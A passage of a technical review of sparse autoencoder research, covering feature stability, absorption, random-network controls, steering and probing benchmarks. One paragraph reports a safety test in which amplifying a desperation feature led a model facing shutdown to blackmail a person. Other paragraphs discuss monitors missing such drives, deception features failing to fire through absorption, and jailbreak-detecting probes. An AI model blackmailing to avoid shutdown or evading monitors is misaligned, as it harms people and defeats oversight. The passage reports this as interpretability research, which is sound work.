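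The same neurons can show both superposition and nonlinear mixing. Suppose A now stands for "light only", B for "tone only" and C for "both", with the three directions still 120 degrees apart and the resting state at (0, 0). This is superposition because two neurons hold three features. It is also nonlinear mixing, because the state for both stimuli, (−0.5, −0.87), is the opposite of the sum of the states for each alone. A linear decoder with weights 0.5 and 0.87 gives 0.5 for either stimulus alone, 0 for neither and −1 for both, so it solves the XOR with a threshold of 0.25. But no linear decoder can tell "at least one stimulus" from "neither", because the resting state lies in the middle of the other three. The ReLU readout recovers all three features exactly, since no more than one is active at a time.

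SAE features can be such combinations. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing depends on the word and the context together, so it is nonlinearly mixed for those two variables. An SAE can therefore reverse the compression while leaving the combinations that the model computed intact. Each useful combination gets its own entry, so the dictionary grows with the number of combinations.

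The prefrontal recordings do not show whether the brain compresses in this way. Rigotti and colleagues recorded 237 neurons under 24 conditions, so their experiment could not have found more features than neurons. Superposition also needs sparse features. In his thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) reports one way sparse activity could arise without a sparsity penalty. Networks trained to remove noise from small photographs became sparser as the noise increased, and they developed receptive fields like those in the early visual system. Brains are noisy too, but this result is only indirect evidence about them.

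### Which tuning errors a dictionary avoids

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from every neuron in a layer, so it avoids neuroscience's bias towards cells that are easy to find. It still has a milder bias against rare concepts, which get no feature, and its features leave out the activity that it fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues reported the unexplained variance, the inactive features and the London boroughs for which they found no feature. Most studies of tuned cells reported less about what their methods missed.

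Researchers also don't have to list variables before training an SAE. The features for Arabic script and faulty code emerged without anyone specifying them, whereas Hubel and Wiesel's successors had to choose to show bars. Researchers still have to test a feature's label afterwards, as Templeton and colleagues did with the misspelling in English prose.

The clearest gain is an explicit reason for the choice of axes. An SAE is trained to find directions that describe the activity with fewer active entries, so researchers need not assume that the neurons' own axes are meaningful. This criterion is justified only to the extent that the model's real features are sparse. It also does not guarantee that a second SAE would find the same directions, which later became a major problem.

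The SAE's loss contains no term for the model's output, so a feature could in principle describe a pattern in the text that the model ignores. Both studies therefore added ablation and steering. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John wants to be alone and asked how he feels. The features that contributed most to the answer "sad" were for sadness and for wanting solitude. Leaving aside features that mark the start of a text, two of the three most active features only tracked the words "be" and "alone".

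A null comparison is optional as well. Bricken and colleagues ran one by shuffling their model's weights and training an SAE on the shuffled model. They found many features for single words, and others they could not interpret, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of a context. They judged these features by inspecting them, without the blind scoring they had used for the real model.

Finally, people usually interpret a sparse autoencoder's features one at a time. Each feature is a direction across many neurons, so it captures some joint structure that single neurons lack. But a variable that follows a curve through activity space may be spread over many features, none of which contains the curve.

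### Sparse autoencoders on brain data

By 2025, the method had returned to neuroscience. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, presents DUNL, a sparse autoencoder for spikes and other recordings. It describes a neuron's average activity as a sum of response shapes, each starting at its own time and with its own strength:

r(t) = Σₖ Σᵢ aₖᵢ·hₖ(t − tₖᵢ)

Here hₖ is one of a few learned shapes, tₖᵢ is a time at which it occurs, and aₖᵢ is its strength then. Unlike a standard SAE, DUNL models how activity unfolds over time, and it can work with a single neuron on a single trial. Suppose a cell responds early to how striking a signal is and later to how much reward it predicts. Two trials could contain the same number of spikes, one with a large early response and the other with a large late one, and averaging over the whole response would hide the difference.

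DUNL separated these two components, salience and value, in recordings of dopamine neurons. It also picked out distinct responses in the olfactory cortex to puffs of odour. Ba describes cells that mix variables as holding several concepts in superposition, but mixing two variables does not meet the stricter definition of superposition. A person still has to label the components DUNL finds, and Ba leaves open whether they are the true ones.

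In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) put an SAE inside POYO+, an AI model trained on recordings of 256 mice in the Allen Brain Observatory to predict what a mouse was seeing and doing from its brain activity. The SAE turned 64 internal values into 192 features, and the best version kept 20 of them active at a time. POYO+ identified the direction and the flicker rate of drifting gratings about 45% of the time each, compared with 12.5% and 20% by chance. Adding the SAE lowered both scores by about five percentage points.

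The features were more selective than the values they replaced. A typical feature responded to about 40% of the combinations of direction and flicker rate, compared with 90% for a typical original value. Removing the features associated with a variable also impaired the model's predictions of that variable. Some of the extra selectivity comes from the method itself, which keeps only 20 of 192 features at any moment and sets the rest to zero. The researchers also plotted each feature against the model's prediction of the stimulus, and the prediction was often wrong, so the plots are not tuning curves in the usual sense. Because the features come from the decoder, they show which patterns help an AI model read the mouse's visual cortex. The rest of the mouse's brain may use different patterns.

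In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) used SAEs to compare artificial networks with one another and with the brain. When two networks represent the same features but mix them differently across their neurons, comparing their neurons makes the networks look less alike than they are. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature and a neuron in the other mixes three independent features equally, their correlation is at most 1/√3, or 0.58.

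They first trained pairs of toy networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair did arrange their shared features differently. Networks with 16 or 32 neurons looked much more alike when compared by SAE features instead of neurons. The effect was weaker for networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because those pairs had few features in common. In full-sized image classifiers, using SAE features improved the match in the deepest layers tested but worsened it in an intermediate layer of one network.

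They then used the networks' activity to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. Replacing the neurons with SAE features improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and by 3.5% for a vision transformer. These figures come from one participant, and the other three showed similar patterns. The improvement is notable because the SAEs were trained without brain data. But Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might help by building new representations instead of separating existing ones. They also had too few brain measurements to train a reliable SAE on the scans themselves, and they are unsure whether brains use superposition at all.

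## 2024 to 2026: whether learned features are stable units

Longon and colleagues could not tell whether their sparse autoencoders had separated existing features or built new ones. The same doubt applies to language models, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against. Researchers have instead varied things that should not matter if the features belong to the model, such as the dictionary's size or the random numbers that training starts from, and checked which features still appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal dictionary as a canonical set of units, one that is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones).

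### Splitting and absorption

The base64 features showed that one feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this splitting in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. They mostly used SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for its small model Gemma 2 2B. One of these SAEs has two features for words that start with L, one for the lower-case letter and one for the capital. A linear decoder recognises these words clearly better with two features than with one. This kind of splitting does little harm, because both features are easy to find and together they cover the concept.

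Absorption is harder to notice. In another of the SAEs, one feature is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". The model can still spell "short", and a linear decoder trained on the whole activation vector detects the S. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the decoder's axis for S, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes about as much to the S direction. Ablating it affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. The ablation had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component from the feature's direction.

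Absorption happens because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one entry that represents a combination than for two separate entries, as with the light and the tone. If "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length one at right angles, a feature along the diagonal rebuilds the word "short" with one entry of 1.41 instead of two entries of 1. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can merge the two without losing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one of them could occur only with another.

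The study found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Its measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature fires in its place. A list of a feature's top examples can't reveal the problem, because it leaves out the words on which the feature fails to fire. Similarly, a feature used to monitor for deceptive behaviour might not fire in cases that a more specific feature had absorbed.

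### Taking one dictionary apart with another

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE dictionaries are complete by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the smaller one lacked that information. If it worsens the reconstruction, the two dictionaries overlap and the combined one counts something twice. A dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure". The nearest feature in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the missing London boroughs were earlier evidence that much larger ones are too.

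Researchers tested whether features are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the features of a first. The second SAE learned to rebuild each of the first's 49,152 GPT-2 feature directions from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. The feature for Albert Einstein was split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

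Leask and colleagues attribute compound features, such as "blue square", to the pressure for sparsity. If each picture shows one of three shapes in one of three colours, a dictionary with six features, one for each shape and each colour, needs two active entries per picture. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. A larger dictionary can therefore be sparser without representing anything new.

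This is good evidence that a feature in a large dictionary need not be a basic unit, but the decomposition alone doesn't show which units are basic. The average of "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" is "blue" plus a constant, so one can also build the simple features from the compounds. The basic directions also explained only 55% of the variance in the larger dictionary, and the remainder may contain what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. To find out whether "blue square" is a unit for the model, one would have to know whether later layers use the colour and the shape separately or respond to the combination, as many prefrontal cells do. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

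### Ninety-six runs with different starting weights

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same data can learn substantially different features if they start from different random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's seventh layer, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights, then looked for each feature of one SAE in the other 95. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if some direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own direction. A feature present in 76 of the 95 has a reappearance rate of 0.8.

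Two random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never have a cosine of 0.7, so a match is not due to chance. But the standard is loose, because directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length.

The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few features were close to the mean. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. Stable features more often had labels such as "the phrase 'so as to'", while unstable features more often had labels such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Given only the labels, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy.

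Unstable features also contribute less. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Masking the unstable features hardly changed the reconstruction and only slightly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions, while masking the stable ones did much more damage. Since these results are averages over randomly chosen groups and ordinary text, a particular unstable feature could still matter for something rare.

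The unstable features still have some structure. As a group, they occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main axes of the space they span in one run also describe the unstable features of other runs well. Unstable features from different runs therefore seem to lie in a common region of activity space but point in different directions within it. The region is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of any direction's squared length, so the overlap between runs is more meaningful for the few leading axes than for the region as a whole.

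Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that this explanation could work. They generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered nearly all of the 80 in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two directions in a plane that are not parallel can describe every point in it, so many different pairs fit the data about equally well. Variables that follow a curve through activity space may create the same ambiguity in real models.

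The main experiment used the smallest GPT-2, an old model that is tiny by the standards of 2026. The researchers repeated it with fewer runs on other layers and models, and the results varied widely:

| Model and layer | Features in the dictionary | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 16,384 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 16,384 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 65,536 | 46.8% | 31.6% |
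| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 16,384 | 0.5% | 68.1% |

Gemma, the newest and largest of the three models, has the fewest unstable features. That is encouraging, but at 2 billion parameters Gemma is still small, and we can't infer from this table how stable a frontier model's features would be.

More training does not eliminate unstable features, whose share in the main setting levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An older kind of SAE, which penalises the sum of the activations, had almost none (0.3%), but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. This suggests that a dictionary can be reproducible partly because it explains less of the variance.

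### Features from networks that have learned nothing

A feature could reappear in every run and still reflect the text more than anything the model learned from it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested for this with Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

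1. The ordinary trained model.
2. The model as it was before any training.
3. The trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance.
4. The same, but with the trained word vectors left in place.
5. The trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE. To score each label, a model received passages with some tokens marked and judged from the label whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. Random guessing would score 0.5.

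In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the version fed noise scored near 0.5. Explained variance and the cosine between the activations and their reconstructions also did not reliably separate trained from random networks. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that their one-layer model scored better than its shuffled copy.

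The labels for features in random networks can still be accurate. Suppose each word vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each direction is present. A layer of random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z the same. An SAE can therefore still find a feature for the word "bridge", and the label "the word 'bridge'" will predict its activity very well. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that these can preserve such structure or even make the activity sparser.

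One measure did differ between the trained and randomised networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomised models.

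Gerasimov and colleagues found that reappearance also works as a test. When they repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although many features still got high scores for their labels. The share may have collapsed because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionary has only 16,384 entries. Even if a random network preserves a separate pattern for every token, each run may have grouped the tokens differently.

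Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score for labels cannot show that the features come from learning, but they do not claim that SAEs miss what trained models have learned. The early studies of learned features therefore repeated, to some extent, neuroscience's old error of omitting a null comparison. Bricken and colleagues did run a control, but later papers most often reported scores that a random network could also achieve. The field corrected this faster than neuroscience, where surrogate data for population recordings came decades after the first tuning curves. A random network is also a more demanding control than most surrogate data, because it processes the same text through the same architecture and lacks only the training.

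Researchers are developing other null comparisons. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) borrows knockoffs from statistics to limit the share of false discoveries. Knockoffs are synthetic variables that copy the correlations among the real ones but have no link to the outcome. The scores themselves remain a weak point. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that, in image models, the standard measures of SAE interpretability correlate neither with one another nor with a score based on automatic labels.

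### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published the best argument so far that the units are real. They start from the assumption that a model's representation of an input x is a sum of features:

f(x) = z₁(x)·a₁ + z₂(x)·a₂ + … + z_M(x)·a_M

Each aᵢ is a fixed direction, and each zᵢ(x) is the nonnegative strength of one feature. At most K of the M features are active for any input, and the directions must differ enough that the strengths can be recovered from f(x).

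They prove that if such a dictionary exists and the inputs are varied enough, it is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary of this kind can describe every input exactly with fewer active features, and one with fewer entries must use at least twice as many active features for some inputs. "Varied enough" means that every combination of K features occurs, with freely varying strengths. The coloured shapes do not meet this condition because no picture is both blue and red, and every picture is fully one colour. If a picture could be faintly blue and clearly square, a single "blue square" direction could not reconstruct it. The disagreement with Leask and colleagues depends partly on how freely the features of real text vary, which nobody has measured directly.

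A second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small, as all real ones probably are. It proves that a dictionary with m entries, trained with the right sparsity, recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where pᵢ is the probability that the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these probabilities for all features rarer than the m-th most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a probability proportional to 1/i², the number of features it covers grows with the square root of m, so a dictionary 256 times as large has only 16 times as many guaranteed features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than that.

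Peng and colleagues tested three predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. They trained the SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They matched features at a cosine of 0.7, as Gerasimov and colleagues did.

1. Features in a small SAE should persist in all larger ones. Of the features in SAEs with 4,096 entries, 73% in one model and 69% in the other had a match in each of the five larger SAEs.
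2. SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% matched across pairs of datasets, while principal components matched at most 15% of the time and usually about 1%.
3. Large SAEs should contain both broad features and the narrower ones within them. For word beginnings, cities and biological species, the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features recovered every level best.

The third prediction contradicts the usual account of splitting, in which a broad feature disappears for good. For words that start with "a", the researchers picked the feature that best matched the letter in each SAE and measured how many of the relevant words activated it:

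| Features in the SAE | Words starting "ab" | Words starting "ap" | Words starting "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" have absorbed the letter, and in the largest SAE the general feature returns. Peng and colleagues compare this to molecules breaking up into atoms. An SAE with room for only one feature learns a blend of the whole family. With a little more room, it learns a feature for each beginning that blends the letter with the ending, and with enough room it learns the letter and the endings separately.

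However, the smaller SAEs could use only 32 active features per text, while the largest could use 128. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the higher limit, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active features. That fits the arithmetic of absorption but gives less support to the idea that larger dictionaries alone will fix it. Chanin and colleagues had found more absorption in wider SAEs, and no width or sparsity setting eliminated it. Their SAEs described single tokens in the residual stream, as did those of Leask and Gerasimov. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test. Until someone runs that test, the theory's best support comes from a kind of model that few people try to explain with SAEs.

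Principal components are also a weak baseline, because they are known to change with the data. A random network would be a stronger one. If it preserves the sparse structure of its input, as Heap and colleagues suggest, its features might also persist across sizes, and that persistence would reflect the text.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features are rarer, and Peng and colleagues found that common features are more likely to persist and to be shared between datasets. Features match less often between different models. In the largest SAEs for the two embedding models, about 11,000 features (8% of each dictionary) had activity that correlated at 0.7 or more between the models.

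### When the data determine the features

Peng and colleagues assume that the model represents its input as a sum of sparse features. Zhou and Klindt prove that under certain conditions training produces such a sum, and that the features can then be recovered. They consider a network that learns to classify inputs generated from hidden variables, and assume the following:

1. The input preserves all the information in the variables.
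2. The logarithm of each label's probability is a weighted sum of the variables, apart from a term that is the same for all labels.
3. Training reaches the lowest possible loss.
4. The network has at least as many neurons as there are independent weighted sums that the labels depend on.

The part of the network's activity that affects its answer is then a weighted sum of the variables. There may be more variables than neurons, so a neuron will usually mix several of them. To recover the individual variables, Zhou and Klindt must also assume that at most k variables are active at once, and that no two sets of values with at most k active variables produce the same activity.

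The three directions 120 degrees apart show what the last condition excludes. A and B, each at a strength of 1, together produce the state (0.5, 0.87), and so does C alone at a strength of −1. If two variables can be active at once and values can be negative, these cases cannot be distinguished from the activity alone. There is no ambiguity if only one variable is ever active at a time.

Even when the answer is unique, an algorithm may not find it. In simulations that met the conditions for a unique answer, a decoder trained on the true values recovered the variables almost perfectly. Sparse dictionary learning, which is not given those values, reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time and did clearly worse when more were active. By comparison, the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 use 64 features per token.

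It is also doubtful that language models meet the fourth condition. Predicting the next token is a classification problem with tens of thousands of possible labels, but GPT-2's activation vector has only 768 entries. If the labels depend on more than 768 independent sums, the best code is generally nonlinear, and no dictionary of fixed directions describes it exactly. Zhou and Klindt consider their largest assumption to be that true sparse variables underlie real data.

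Basis dependence therefore returns in SAEs, but only for part of the dictionary. In one respect a learned feature is less secure than a tuned cell, because an unstable feature may exist only in one training run, while a neuron exists whether or not anyone records it. However, interpretability researchers can retrain an SAE and publish each feature's reappearance rate next to its label, whereas an experimenter could never rerun a monkey's cortex with new axes to see which labels still applied. They can also build a dictionary from the features that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and was more stable, although some features drifted towards less reproducible directions during this training.

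## 2025 to 2026: whether a feature that responds to a concept also acts on it

A feature can reappear in every training run and still have no effect on the model's answer. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner give an example in the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). They asked a model to name the colour of grass in one word and examined two of the features that became active. Both responded most strongly to code about the colour green, directly raised the probability of words for green, and were active on the same token in similar middle layers. Anyone labelling them from their strongest examples would call both "green". But inhibiting feature B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting feature A left it unchanged. Citing feature A to explain the answer would repeat neuroscience's error of taking a response as evidence of use.

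### Ranking features by their connections

A feature in the middle of a model affects the output mostly through later features, so Goel and colleagues looked at what each green feature connects to. Their features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of several layers instead of one. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of what the earlier feature adds to the model's state and the weights used to calculate the later feature's activation.

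A large virtual weight means little if the two features are never active in the same text. The researchers therefore adjusted each weight according to how the two features are active together in real text, a measure they call TWERA. As a simplified example, suppose a green feature has a virtual weight of 0.9 with a feature for paint brands and 0.4 with a feature that makes the model write "green". If the paint feature is active on 1% of the tokens where the green feature is active, and the writing feature on 50%, multiplying each weight by its percentage gives 0.009 and 0.2, so the second connection ranks far higher.

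Feature A connected to features that predict the next digits of a hex colour code, the notation web pages use for colours. Feature B connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". So the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green while inhibiting feature A, and the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then collected 10 groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike by the usual descriptions, but only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The researchers converted the right feature's rank to a scale from 0 (ranked first) to 1 (ranked last), on which guessing gives 0.5:

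| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4 and 0.355 to about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing, so the connections help only a little. The result for top examples is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose groups whose top examples looked alike. It can't be used to estimate how often a label misleads for an ordinary feature, and 10 groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

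The same problem arises in safety tests. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one had connections suggesting that it led the model to act on desperation rather than discuss it. Strengthening that feature, but not the others, made the model resort to blackmail. Someone monitoring one of the other features could therefore detect talk of desperation but miss what drives the blackmail.

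### Features that read and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, had already measured how rarely a feature is good at both detecting a concept and producing it. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most strongly promotes when projected straight onto the model's vocabulary. The feature's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. To get its output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly activated the feature. They then calculated

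P = (1 − r/V)·p

where r is the rank of the most likely token on the list, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature activated minus P without it. If steering takes a listed token from almost zero probability to first place with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

One feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced fluent sentences about someone's hair. In a sample of 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and few features had both.

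Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. They may still be useful, because neither measure can detect a feature that works through other features, as the green ones do.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap after a probe's direction was broken into SAE features. The probe separates true statements from false ones, and removing its whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with that direction changed behaviour on 6.8%. Removing a different set of 16, which were aligned with the probe and also had a strong local influence on the output, changed it on 12.1%, or two-thirds of the full effect. Removing random features changed it on 0.7%. A few of the 16,384 features can therefore account for much of a direction's effect, but alignment with the direction is not enough to identify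 them.

### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

If learned features are the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should need less data and make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They trained detectors, called probes, on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression (a linear decoder that outputs a probability), applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

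Comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would favour the SAEs, so the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new examples. With plenty of balanced training data, this practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but would do slightly worse on average than someone without SAE probes.

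Adding SAEs gave no improvement on average even when data were scarce or unbalanced, where they had seemed more likely to help. An SAE probe also didn't beat logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and SAE probes often generalised less well to altered text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, worked across languages.

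An earlier Anthropic report had found a small advantage for SAE probes. It used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt and, for the baseline, the highest raw activation along each axis. This weakens the baseline, because those axes need not mean anything. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest activation of each feature, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks against a baseline that saw only the last token, but on 8.7% against one that learned which tokens to attend to. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had found a strong baseline.

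### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering models. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, taken from labels that an automated system had given to SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples for the supervised methods, some with the concept and some without.

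For steering, a second language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0, so a model that only repeats the concept's name fails.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
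|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows help distinguish problems with the dictionary from problems with its labels. The dictionary usually contained a feature that could detect the concept, but it was often not the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues accept that shallow automatic labels partly explain the SAEs' poor results. However, choosing a feature that detected the concept better did not improve steering at all, so better labels of the same kind would not have fixed steering.

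The linear probe has the same weakness, partly because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose the first entry of an activation vector is c + n and the second is n, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and n is unrelated noise. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), but the concept moves the activations along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second entry, which may affect later layers as if something else had changed. The difference between class averages gives (1, 0), and in *AxBench* it steered better than the probe while detecting about as well. An SAE avoids this particular mistake because it has separate directions for reading and writing, but its writing direction is still trained only to help reconstruct the activations.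 A concept that follows a curve through activity space may also have no single direction to steer along.

Arad and colleagues showed that the choice of feature accounts for part of the gap. In two layers of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised their steering scores from 0.293 to 0.546 and from 0.387 to 0.470, gains of 86% and 21%. They call the improvement two- to threefold, but that compares their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Their unfiltered scores were already higher than those, perhaps because they drew different instructions. The filter also dropped concepts whose features scored too low, while the competing methods were tested on all of them. Prompting scored about 1.07 in both layers.

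Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, so that a feature active throughout posts tagged "baseball" was labeled "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each one. In several forums, the SAEs then came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench*. Leaving out the filter for output scores made only a modest difference, so a feature with a reliable label for what it detects often produced that concept when used for steering. This weakens any claim that what a feature responds to is unrelated to what it does. But these were carefully selected features for common topics, and they still steered less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and see more value in using it to check labels than to control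 models that people use.

### Google DeepMind changes priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to safety work. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise when a user wanted help with something harmful, then tested them on new datasets with unseen jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Some of the new prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to rewrite a harmful instruction in capital letters.

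A linear probe on the raw activations scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 0.5 is chance. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the SAEs briefly on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one on the original activations on unfamiliar prompts, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

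The team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority because SAEs had failed in several tests, including *AxBench*, the 113 probing tasks and its own experiment, and had known flaws such as absorption. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data. They had already helped in this experiment, where a question-mark feature showed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Removing that difference probably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes the team's move towards problems whose solutions researchers can test on current models.

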